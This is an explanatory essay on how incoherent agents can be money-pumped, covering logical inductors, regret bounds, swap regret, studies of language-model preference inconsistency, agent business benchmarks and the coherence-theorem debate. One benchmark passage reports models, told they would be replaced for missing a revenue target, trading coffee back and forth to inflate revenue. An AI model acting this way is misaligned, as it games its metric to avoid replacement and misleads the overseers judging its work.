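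For example, suppose the reasoner always gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 0.5, and a trader buys one ticket a day for 50 cents. Until the theorem prover proves the statement, the trader has risked 50 cents for each day so far. After that, the trader gains a certain 50 cents every day. The total reaches $5,000 after 10,000 days and keeps growing, so the trader exploits the reasoner.

A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. Polynomial time here means that the trader's computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that its probabilities must eventually settle down. The argument goes as follows:

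- Suppose the price of some ticket keeps dropping below 45 cents and later rising above 55 cents, forever.
- A trader waits until the price is below 45 cents and buys one ticket.
- It waits until the price is above 55 cents and sells the ticket, making at least 10 cents whether or not the statement is true.
- It then repeats the process. It never holds more than one ticket, so it never risks more than 45 cents, but its total profit grows without limit.

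If the price keeps moving between *p* − *d* and *p* + *d*, this trader earns at least 2*d* each time, however small the gap. The trader would then exploit the reasoner, which is impossible if the reasoner is a logical inductor. Every price of a logical inductor must therefore approach a limit.

The limits must also be coherent. Suppose two statements can't both be true, but the price of "one or the other" settles one cent away from the sum of their separate prices. A trader can wait until the theorem prover has shown that the statements exclude each other and the prices have almost settled. From then on it can buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one, earning about one cent each time.

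A logical inductor can therefore be incoherent every day, yet any polynomial-time trader with limited losses can win only a finite total from it. But the definition sets no single maximum for all traders, and it doesn't specify how large any one trader's total can be. Garrabrant and colleagues say the bounds on how quickly the probabilities improve are poor, and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A guarantee about the limit may be of no use to an agent that makes 10,000 decisions, because a trader might make nearly all its profit during those decisions.

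The guarantee also doesn't cover traders with more computing power than the inductor. If a logical inductor can't predict a distant digit of π, it learns to give a probability of about 0.1 to that digit being a 7. A trader with a faster computer might already know the digit. It would buy a ticket that pays $1 on a 7 for 10 cents when the digit is a 7, and sell one for 10 cents when it isn't. This earns 90 cents on about a tenth of the digits and 10 cents on the rest, an average of 18 cents. The trader makes about $1,800 over 10,000 digits, and its profits keep growing in proportion to the number of digits.

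### Defensive forecasting

Garrabrant and colleagues require that traders change their orders gradually as prices change. Otherwise, a trader could buy a ticket whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, so it would trade at every price. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had used this fact in 2005 in a method they called defensive forecasting. Suppose a bettor announces how many $1 tickets it would buy at each possible price, with negative numbers for sales. The number changes gradually with the price. The forecaster then chooses its probability as follows:

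- If the bettor would buy nothing at some price, the forecaster states that price as its probability, and the bettor can't win anything.
- If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster states a probability of 1. The ticket costs $1 and pays at most $1.
- If the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster states 0. The bettor receives nothing for the ticket and may have to pay out.

The bettor therefore never makes a profit, whatever happens. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the event, because the bettor's offers reveal any error the bettor knows how to exploit. For example, if the bettor buys when the price is below the past frequency of the event and sells when it is above, the forecaster states the past frequency.

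With several bettors, the forecaster applies the same rule to their combined orders. If 1,000 bettors start with $1 each and never risk more than they own, their combined wealth can't rise above $1,000, so no single bettor can ever hold more than that. There was no limit on the wealth of the exploiter who reinvested against a fixed forecast.

Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) restates the method as making predictions by correcting past mistakes, and derives simple algorithms for calibration and for combining expert advice. The forecaster needs to know the bettor's strategy before it states a probability, so an exploiter that keeps its strategy secret can still win.

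### What a calibrated forecaster can still lose

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) discusses Foster and Vohra's 1998 result that a forecaster can guarantee calibration whatever the weather. But a bettor can still profit from any pattern that a calibrated forecaster misses, as in the earlier case of the two kinds of day. In an extreme example from the paper, it rains every other day while the forecaster always says 50 percent. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains then sells for 50 cents, so anyone who notices the pattern can make 50 cents a day by buying a ticket before wet days and selling one before dry days, or $5,000 over 10,000 days.

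Foster and Hart also describe a simple way to correct a miscalibrated forecaster as it goes along. Their method replaces each probability the forecaster gives with the frequency of rain on earlier days when it gave the same probability. They prove that this lowers the forecaster's Brier score by about the amount that miscalibration had added, even if an adversary chooses the weather.

This correction changes how losses grow in the running example, where an agent says 0.50 and the true probability is 0.52. The table compares an agent that never changes its forecast with one that forecasts the past frequency. The exploiter knows the true probability and buys or sells one $1 ticket per decision, whichever is profitable on average.

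| Number of decisions | Random prices, agent never learns | Random prices, agent learns | Exploiter, agent never learns | Exploiter, agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.02 | $0.65 | $2 | $7 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $1.20 | $200 | $79 |
| 1,000,000 | $200 | $1.80 | $20,000 | $800 |

After *s* observations, the past frequency typically differs from the true probability by about 0.5/√*s*. The exploiter earns an amount equal to this error on each ticket, so its total earnings grow with √*n*. With random prices, the cost depends on the square of the error. That square falls in proportion to 1/*s*, so the total cost grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

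Learning makes the agent worse off over the first 100 decisions, because an estimate based on a few observations is less accurate than its original guess of 0.50. The agent would do better if it started from that guess and adjusted it gradually.

### Regret that grows with the square root

An agent may have to choose between actions without stating any probabilities. Its *regret* is how much worse it did over a run than the best policy in a stated comparison class, usually the policies that choose the same option every time.

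An agent that always chooses whichever option has paid the most so far can end up earning nothing. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an opponent can predict each choice and make it pay nothing while every other option pays $1. Over *n* decisions, at least one option would have paid *n*/2 dollars or more if chosen every time. An opponent can do the same to any rule that doesn't use randomness.

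A method called exponential weights avoids this. If payoffs range from 0 to *h*, the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to

(1 + *η*)^(the option's total payoff so far / *h*),

where *η* is a learning rate. This is the same kind of formula as Hanson's price rule, with past payoffs in place of tickets sold, and *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) develops the connection.

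With *k* options, the average regret over *n* decisions is at most

*ηhn* + (*h*/*η*) ln *k*.

A high learning rate makes the first term large, because the agent overreacts to chance or to an opponent's tricks. A low rate makes the second term large, because the agent takes a long time to find the good options. The two terms are equal when *η* = √(ln *k*/*n*), and the bound is then

2*h*√(*n* ln *k*).

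The regret per decision therefore falls towards zero. Hartline cites a similar bound, 2.63*h*√(*nk* ln *k*), for an agent that sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

Suppose an exploiter repeatedly offers an agent 50 cents for a $1 ticket on an event with probability 0.52, and the agent can sell or refuse. Refusing every offer costs nothing, so the agent's average total loss can't exceed its regret. With two options and payoffs that differ by at most $1, regret is at most $167 over 10,000 decisions and $1,665 over a million. An agent that always sells would lose an average of $200 and $20,000, respectively. The regret bound is lower than the loss from always selling only after about 7,000 decisions.

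### How an exploiter can profit from a low-regret agent

An exploiter can sometimes make a steady profit even from an agent with low regret. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) describes a seller who offers one item per round to a learning buyer. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter. With a fixed price, the seller can make at most 25 cents per round on average, or $2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

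The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first 5,000 rounds and then charging $1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value of the item, and buys as long as buying has paid off overall at that value:

- When the item is worth $1, the buyer always buys and never loses.
- When it is worth 50 cents, the buyer gains 50 cents each time in the first half and loses 50 cents each time in the second. Its total gain reaches zero only at the end, so it keeps buying.
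- When it is worth 25 cents, the buyer gains 25 cents each time in the first half and then loses 75 cents each time. It stops after about 6,667 rounds.

The seller makes one sale per round for 1,667 rounds, then one every two rounds for 3,333 rounds, which brings in about $3,333. Yet the buyer has almost no regret, because for each value of the item, neither always buying nor never buying would have left the buyer better off. The seller can take almost the entire value of the items, about $5,000, by offering the buyer more possible bids.

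Braverman and colleagues show that this works against any *mean-based* learner, which rarely chooses an option whose average past payoff is clearly worse than the best option's. Exponential weights and several other standard methods are mean-based. The buyer can't know whether the high prices will last, so its behavior may be less foolish than it looks. Braverman and colleagues also cite a study by Nekipelov and colleagues in which most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with low-regret learning.

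When the item was worth 50 cents, the buyer would have done better to copy what it did when the item was worth 25 cents and stop at the same point. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that also has low regret relative to policies of copying its own behavior at other values. A seller facing this algorithm can make only slightly more than the $2,500 from a fixed price.

### What low swap regret adds

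*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) describes a game in which the same problem occurs without any hidden values. The exploiter chooses between Top and Bottom, and the agent between Left, Middle and Right. Each cell below shows the exploiter's payoff and then the agent's, with 0.01 in place of the paper's small positive number.

| Exploiter's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
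|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the exploiter had to announce a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom, and the agent gave its best response, the exploiter could earn at most 0 on average. This maximum is the *Stackelberg value* of the game.

Instead, the exploiter plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. An agent that always chooses the action with the best past total plays Left in the first half. By the end of that half, the totals are 50 for Left, −5,000 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the exploiter switches to Bottom, Left loses 1 per round, so the agent changes to Right after 50 rounds. Middle would now earn the agent 1 per round, but its total is so low that the agent doesn't choose it before the end. The exploiter earns 2 in each of the last 4,950 rounds, or 9,900 in total.

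The agent ends with a total of 0. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have given 0, and Left would have given −4,950, so the agent's regret is zero. But it would have earned 4,950 more if it had played Middle instead every time it played Right.

*Swap regret* measures this missed gain. Each option contributes the extra amount the agent would have gained by switching to the best single replacement in every round where it chose that option. The sum over all options is the swap regret, which here is 4,950.

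Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any low-regret method into one with low swap regret. The agent runs a separate copy of the method for each option, and each copy learns mainly from the rounds in which the agent is likely to choose its option. According to Hartline, the total swap regret is then at most 2*h*√(*nk* ln *k*). With three options (*k* = 3), payoffs from −1 to 1 (*h* = 2) and 10,000 rounds (*n* = 10,000), this is about 726.

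When such an agent changes to Right, the copy responsible for Right has little evidence against Middle from earlier rounds. It soon learns that Middle pays better, and the exploiter's plan fails. Deng and colleagues prove that against any agent with low swap regret, the exploiter's average payoff per round can't stay above the Stackelberg value in the long run. Conversely, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learning method doesn't guarantee low swap regret, an exploiter can beat the Stackelberg value in some game by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

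Deng and colleagues show that ordinary low regret is enough, without this extra protection, if the agent has only two options or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount. In a simple money pump or Dutch book, the exploiter gains whatever the agent loses. If the agent can refuse to trade and has low regret compared with always refusing, its total loss therefore grows more slowly than the number of offers. The seller's trick worked because the item was worth something only to the buyer, who had private information about its value.

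Low swap regret has limits too. Hartline notes that games with private information or several stages require even stronger conditions. The exploiter's advantage can also disappear very slowly. In a version of one of Hartline's examples, each wrong choice loses the agent a tenth of a cent and gains the exploiter $1. After 10,000 such mistakes, the agent would have a swap regret of only $10, but the exploiter would have collected $10,000. A rule that limits the agent's loss may therefore do little to limit the exploiter's profit.

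These regret bounds also assume that each decision affects only its own payoff, so they don't cover an agent whose early mistakes change its later options. The self-torturer can't turn the dial back, so learning at setting 500 that he should have stopped at 250 doesn't undo the harm.

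## What has been measured in AI agents

How much an AI agent could lose depends on how inconsistent its choices are and on whether it repeats its errors over a long run. Researchers have measured these two things separately in language models. No published study seems to have run a money pump on a language model and recorded how the loss grows with the number of trades.

### Choices that no single ranking explains

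Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models that anyone can download to compare pairs of items from four lists of 50. The models chose which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model received every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings.

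Researchers usually assume that a model has one hidden score for each item and adds independent noise every time it chooses. If so, a model that picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time must pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. If it picks A over C only 55 percent of the time, it falls 15 percentage points short of that minimum.

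Chance alone produces some shortfalls, so Chawla and colleagues simulated many sets of answers from a single noisy ranking and compared their shortfalls with the real ones. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and list. To rule out wording and order as causes, they held both fixed, and the models failed the test in every combination. For example, GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

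Failing this test is a weaker fault than having cyclic preferences. The model that picks A over C 55 percent of the time still usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C. The models also never had to pay for a swap, so these results don't measure *λ*, the average payment per trade that an exploiter could collect.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and uses one at random for each choice. For example, it might be equally likely to rank three items A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. It would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time.

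If this agent pays a cent whenever the ranking it is using favors a swap, an exploiter who keeps offering the next item in the cycle makes a sale on two offers out of three, or about $67 over 10,000 offers. An agent with only two items, which prefers each of them half the time, would lose about $50. Most of the loss therefore comes from the agent switching rankings at random, and the cycle adds only about $17.

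The estimated number of rankings varied from one to almost five, with no simple pattern. For city populations, the estimate was about one for the newer and larger of two Qwen models and three for the older one, but for the moral dilemmas it was nearly three for both. The estimate for people's answers to those dilemmas was also more than two. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the method found a single ranking on three of the four lists, although the test had rejected a single ranking on those three. So a mixture of rankings can't explain all the inconsistency.

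### Consistent investors with a weakness for layout

Economic choices look more coherent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models scored perfectly or nearly so at ranking investments consistently and at rejecting options with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation.

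The models did worse when irrelevant details changed. Moving an option on the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so these shifts affected the choice only when two options were almost equally good.

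The models may have ranked investments more consistently than city populations because they could read the returns on the menu but had to recall the populations. Simplicity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. An investment described by two numbers can reasonably be ranked in fewer ways than a joke, but a population is only one number, and most models were inconsistent about that too.

Sensitivity to layout could be enough for a money pump. Suppose two investments are equally good, but the model values whichever comes first on the menu at one cent more. An exploiter can put the investment the model doesn't hold at the top of the menu, charge a cent for the swap, then reverse the order and charge again. This gives a *λ* of one cent, or $100 over 10,000 swaps, even though the model's preferences contain no cycle under any fixed layout. The one-cent figure is invented, and a model that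 remembered the previous swap might refuse the next one.

### Arbitrage against forecasts

For probabilities, researchers already had a measure in money. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treated a model's forecasts as the opening prices of a market maker that uses Hanson's rule, with *b* equal to $1. Their measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. If the model gives an event the probability *q*₁ and its negation *q*₂, this profit in dollars is

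−2 ln[√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₂)) + √((1 − *q*₁)*q*₂)].

| Probability of the event | Probability of its negation | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 cents |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 cents |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 cent |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 5.7 cents |

A gap ten times as large gives about a hundred times the profit, because the trader can buy more tickets before the prices become consistent. In each of the last two rows, the total differs from 1 by 0.10, but the error is more profitable when the prices are near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure.

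One study applied ten consistency rules to forecasters built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules and near zero for others.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that generates related questions, answers them, and uses arbitrage between the answers to correct them. Its forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the corrections, but not under other rules, and they became no more accurate. An exploiter could still have targeted a relationship between questions that the forecaster hadn't checked.

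Newer models still have the problem. In 2026, Filbry and colleagues found Dutch books in separate chats, and Andrews and Sarkar found them in forecasts of stock returns.

### Businesses run by models

A model that runs a business has to make many connected decisions with money at stake. Vending-Bench (2025) tests whether a model can run a simulated vending-machine business, and in Project Vend (2025) Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop. CoffeeBench (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole supply chain.

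Two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade with one another for 90 simulated days. Each firm starts with $7,000 in cash and takes hundreds to thousands of actions. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the models and for two simple programs.

| Who runs the roaster | Net income | Gross margin |
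|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| A program with fixed trading rules | $3,163 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |
| A program that does nothing | −$2,806 | – |

The gap between the top two is smaller than the variation between Sonnet's own runs, so either might be better. Sonnet earned about half of what Sugiura and colleagues optimistically estimate was possible. This shortfall of roughly $16,000 is regret, which can arise without anyone exploiting the agent. If Sonnet took 1,000 actions, the shortfall averages $16 per action.

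The farmers came closest to being exploited. Sonnet offered them 15 percent less than their asking price on average, while the other models offered 2 to 9 percent less. The farmers rejected more of Sonnet's offers, but they also lowered their asking prices further, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram instead of $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farms to the roaster.

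The farmers repeatedly gave in to low offers, but this doesn't show that they were incoherent. They had only two roasters to sell to, and their beans spoiled after 60 days. A farmer with a perfectly consistent valuation might accept $4 rather than risk selling nothing. Exploiting incoherence would require something like buying beans from a farmer at $4 and selling the same beans back at $6, again and again. Sugiura and colleagues report no such trades.

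Some losses have causes other than incoherence. Gemini 3.8 Flash sold coffee for little more than it cost, which is bad pricing. An agent that forgets an invoice and pays a late fee has a bookkeeping problem, and an agent that believes a customer's false story may have consistent preferences given what it believes. An exploiter can repeat any of these losses if the agent never learns, so a growing loss doesn't by itself show incoherence. The test is whether the agent, given the same information throughout, would accept a series of trades at its own prices that returns it to where it started with less money.

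GPT-6 Astra wrote a script to handle much of its trading. The script accepted any offer above a minimum price. Buyers can't persuade a script to make an exception, but if the minimum is too low, every buyer who discovers it gets the same bargain until the agent changes the script.

Sugiura and colleagues also found circular trades that look like a money pump. In separate 30-day runs, they told both roasters that they would be replaced if they missed a revenue target of $20,000. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, the two firms sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee for $30,000 in every run. The trades canceled out, so neither firm lost coffee or money, but anyone who judged the firms by their revenue was misled. Two of the other models usually accepted Astra's proposals, but Sonnet always refused.

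### How success falls with the length of a task

Software tests reveal more about long runs because they compare tasks of many lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In early 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

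The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the new tasks, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

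Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by the agent's 50 percent horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time on one day's work would succeed a quarter of the time on two days' work. One would expect this if a task consists of many steps and failing any of them means failing the task.

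In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more general curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

exp[−(*t*/*s*)*ᵏ*],

where *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

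The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours. (The 0.6 comes from earlier models, so the last column is only an illustration.)

| | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80 percent success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| Longest task with 99 percent success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Success rate on a 54-hour task | 25 percent | 35 percent |
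| Success rate on a 270-hour task | 0.1 percent | 6 percent |

If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, it does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones than it would with a constant rate. Ord notes that another curve fits the data slightly better and makes the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 percent of the time about 20 times as long, so nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete with high reliability.

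### Why the curve may mislead

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve can't be used to tell whether failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Ord had mentioned the reason in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1 percent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 20 percent chance. The average failure rate is 10.5 percent in the first hour but only 1.3 percent in the twenty-first, because by then nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks.

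Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the 50 percent horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs should be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites a calculation from METR's data in which it is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under Zhao's model, this corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, so failure would become more likely as a task goes on.

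Even that conclusion assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with two reasoning models, on an artificial task whose steps a program could check one by one. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The biggest cause seemed to be that the longer task had longer lists in its prompt.

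This could explain a result in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1 percent of short runs but 25 percent of very long ones. The paper attributes this to agents persisting in early errors. But an agent that hasn't finished the first part has had little time to build on its errors, so Zhao's explanation seems more likely unless the first parts were also bigger in the very long runs.

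The same paper emphasizes that success often falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded in 75.8 percent of short runs, which predicts 33 percent for runs four times as long, but it succeeded in only 22 percent of those. The average over all ten models, however, fell more slowly than predicted, from 76.3 percent to 50.5 percent, while a constant error rate would give about 34 percent.

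If longer tasks make each decision harder, errors grow faster than the number of decisions, even if no error causes another. For example, if the error rate per decision rose by 10 percent each time the task doubled in length, going from 100 to 10,000 decisions would multiply the errors by about 188 instead of 100.

Errors also seem to cause further errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, for the same model and task, an agent's next tool call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the expected path when its previous call strayed. If the effect reaches only the next call, it multiplies the total number of stray calls by 1/(1 − 0.227), or about 1.29. The total would still grow in proportion to the length of the run. Faster growth would require damage that lasts much longer than one step, as in the worst cases of imitation learning.

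### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use "incoherence" in a different sense. They asked models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance, which comes from its answers differing between attempts. They call the share of the error that is variance *error-incoherence*. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no error-incoherence, although its probabilities might still be open to a Dutch book.

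In these tests, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more thought, but that doesn't fully explain the rise. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones had a higher share than shorter ones but about the same accuracy. Larger models had a lower share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their share was the same or higher. The commercial models tested date from 2025.

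An agent can lose less over a long run when more of its error is variance rather than bias. Suppose an agent misjudges prices by 2 cents on each of 10,000 trades. If every error goes against it, it loses $200. If the direction is random, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically a gain or loss of about $2. The errors don't cancel if someone can see the current error and exploit it, or if each error ruins a task.

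Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias, and with 16 attempts the variance falls to a sixteenth. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the real world, which usually can't go back and try again. They expect failures on long, complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction is about failures that nobody deliberately causes, and someone exploiting the agent might produce a more regular pattern.

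### Many copies of one agent

A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. If a thousand copies each make ten decisions, that is 10,000 decisions, perhaps within minutes. Someone who finds a trade that costs one copy a cent per decision can use it against all the others without searching again. The company then loses $100, the same as if one copy had made every decision. But each copy loses only ten cents, so its own record contains little evidence that anything is wrong.

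When copies of an agent share a weakness, their total losses are less predictable, even if no one exploits it. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 percent chance of making a costly mistake. On average, ten will make it, and if the mistakes are independent, the number will usually be between 4 and 16. If the copies all succeed or fail together, there is a 99 percent chance of no mistakes and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. Real copies are probably somewhere in between, because they have the same training but receive different instructions and their answers vary randomly.

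In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested markets in which 20 copies of one model traded an asset for 30 rounds. The asset was worth 14 units. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price typically stayed within about 0.7 units of that value. With the older GPT-3.5, the price kept rising and was typically about 5 units off. Every copy of GPT-3.5 tended to forecast prices that were too high, so the market had no traders with lower forecasts to sell to the others.

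When Henning and colleagues put six different models into one market, the typical pricing error was about 2.4 units. No model gained much at the others' expense, and the worst finished with only 3 percent less than the best. GPT-3.5 ended slightly ahead of GPT-4o, which had priced the asset far better in its own market. A variety of traders doesn't guarantee good prices, though, since the average price in markets with only human traders was about 20 units off.

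### Agents that forget between sessions

Many of the earlier limits on losses depend on the agent remembering its past choices. The postcard collector who never returns to a card with less money than before can overpay by at most 4 cents. If the collector forgets its trades at the end of every session, an exploiter can take up to 4 cents per session, so the maximum loss grows in proportion to the number of sessions and reaches $40 after 1,000.

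An agent that learns but keeps forgetting can also lose more than one that never learns. The earlier forecaster that learned from past frequencies lost about $7 to an exploiter over 100 decisions and $79 over 10,000. If it starts again every 100 decisions, it loses about $7 each time, or $700 over the 10,000, compared with the $200 it would lose if it never learned.

The market experiments above gave the models some memory. Henning and colleagues let each copy write notes for its later rounds, and the agents in CoffeeBench keep their full history and summarize it when it gets too long. Those results may understate what an exploiter could take from an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. A record that carries over between sessions would restore the postcard collector's 4-cent limit, as long as the agent checks the record before each trade and the exploiter can't alter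 it.

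## Does the threat of exploitation push agents towards coherence?

An agent that checks a record before each trade is harder to exploit, but its preferences are as incoherent as before. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI systems to go further and become coherent, because incoherent systems would be open to exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this argument to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It runs roughly as follows:

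- If an agent's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
- Advanced AI systems will not be open to such trades.
- Advanced AI systems will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility.

The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent acts as if it maximizes this average if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

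- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse when it is low enough.

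In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, notes that people who use this argument often take it as a reason to expect such systems to pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist shutdown.

### Whether every violation leads to a sure loss

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the premise about sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to expected utility but does not concern losses. The Dutch Book theorem concerns losses, but it restricts an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Under the complete class theorem, an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid policies that some other policy matches or beats in every circumstance and beats in at least one. But that theorem assumes completeness and transitivity.

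Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend with a money pump. Suppose an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to either one. If the agent were exactly indifferent, it would prefer whichever option came with the dollar. An exploiter might get the agent to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But the agent doesn't prefer either swap, so it is free to refuse.

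Thornley proposes a policy for such agents: never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent that had given up the egg would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. The postcard collector's rule was similar, but it made the collector refuse swaps the collector wanted. Thornley's policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backward from them.

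Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an exploiter could swap the unranked goods in whichever direction completes a money pump, since the agent wouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent with this policy would object.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the policy makes an agent look more coherent over time. Once it has chosen the egg over the album, for example, it must act as if it prefers the egg to the album minus a dollar. After enough varied choices, it would act as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen.

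The policy also requires memory. If an agent turns down one option in each of 10,000 decisions and compares each new offer with every option it has already turned down, it makes about 50 million comparisons. That is easy for a program that compares numbers, but not for a language model that has to generate reasoning for each one.

Thornley later became less sure that advanced agents would know in advance which trades they'll be offered. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C. It might pick C over A, pay a cent to swap C for B, and pay another cent to swap B for A. It could have had A for free, and an agent that foresaw the offers would have taken it. Without that foresight, the money pump seems to work, so Thornley allows that there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

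Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds, at least for predicting how AI systems behave, and attacks the argument for continuity instead. An agent might be so averse to outcome C that it would pay a cent to avoid even the smallest chance of it. Over 10,000 decisions that each carry a one-in-a-billion risk of C, this agent could spend a total of $100 to avoid a combined risk of about one in 100,000. This isn't a sure loss, though it may look wasteful, because the agent gets a reduction in risk that it considers worth the money.

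### Whether advanced agents would avoid exploitation

There is some reason to expect advanced systems to avoid exploitation, because developers work hard to make them competent and less competent systems tend to drop out of use. But Bales doubts that these pressures would remove every inconsistency.

Some successful institutions are exploitable in principle. On a company board, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, yet many companies in highly competitive markets decide by majority vote.

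An inconsistency is also harmless until someone exploits it. The exploiter has to know about the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. If the inconsistency concerns a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to that mineral can exploit the agent.

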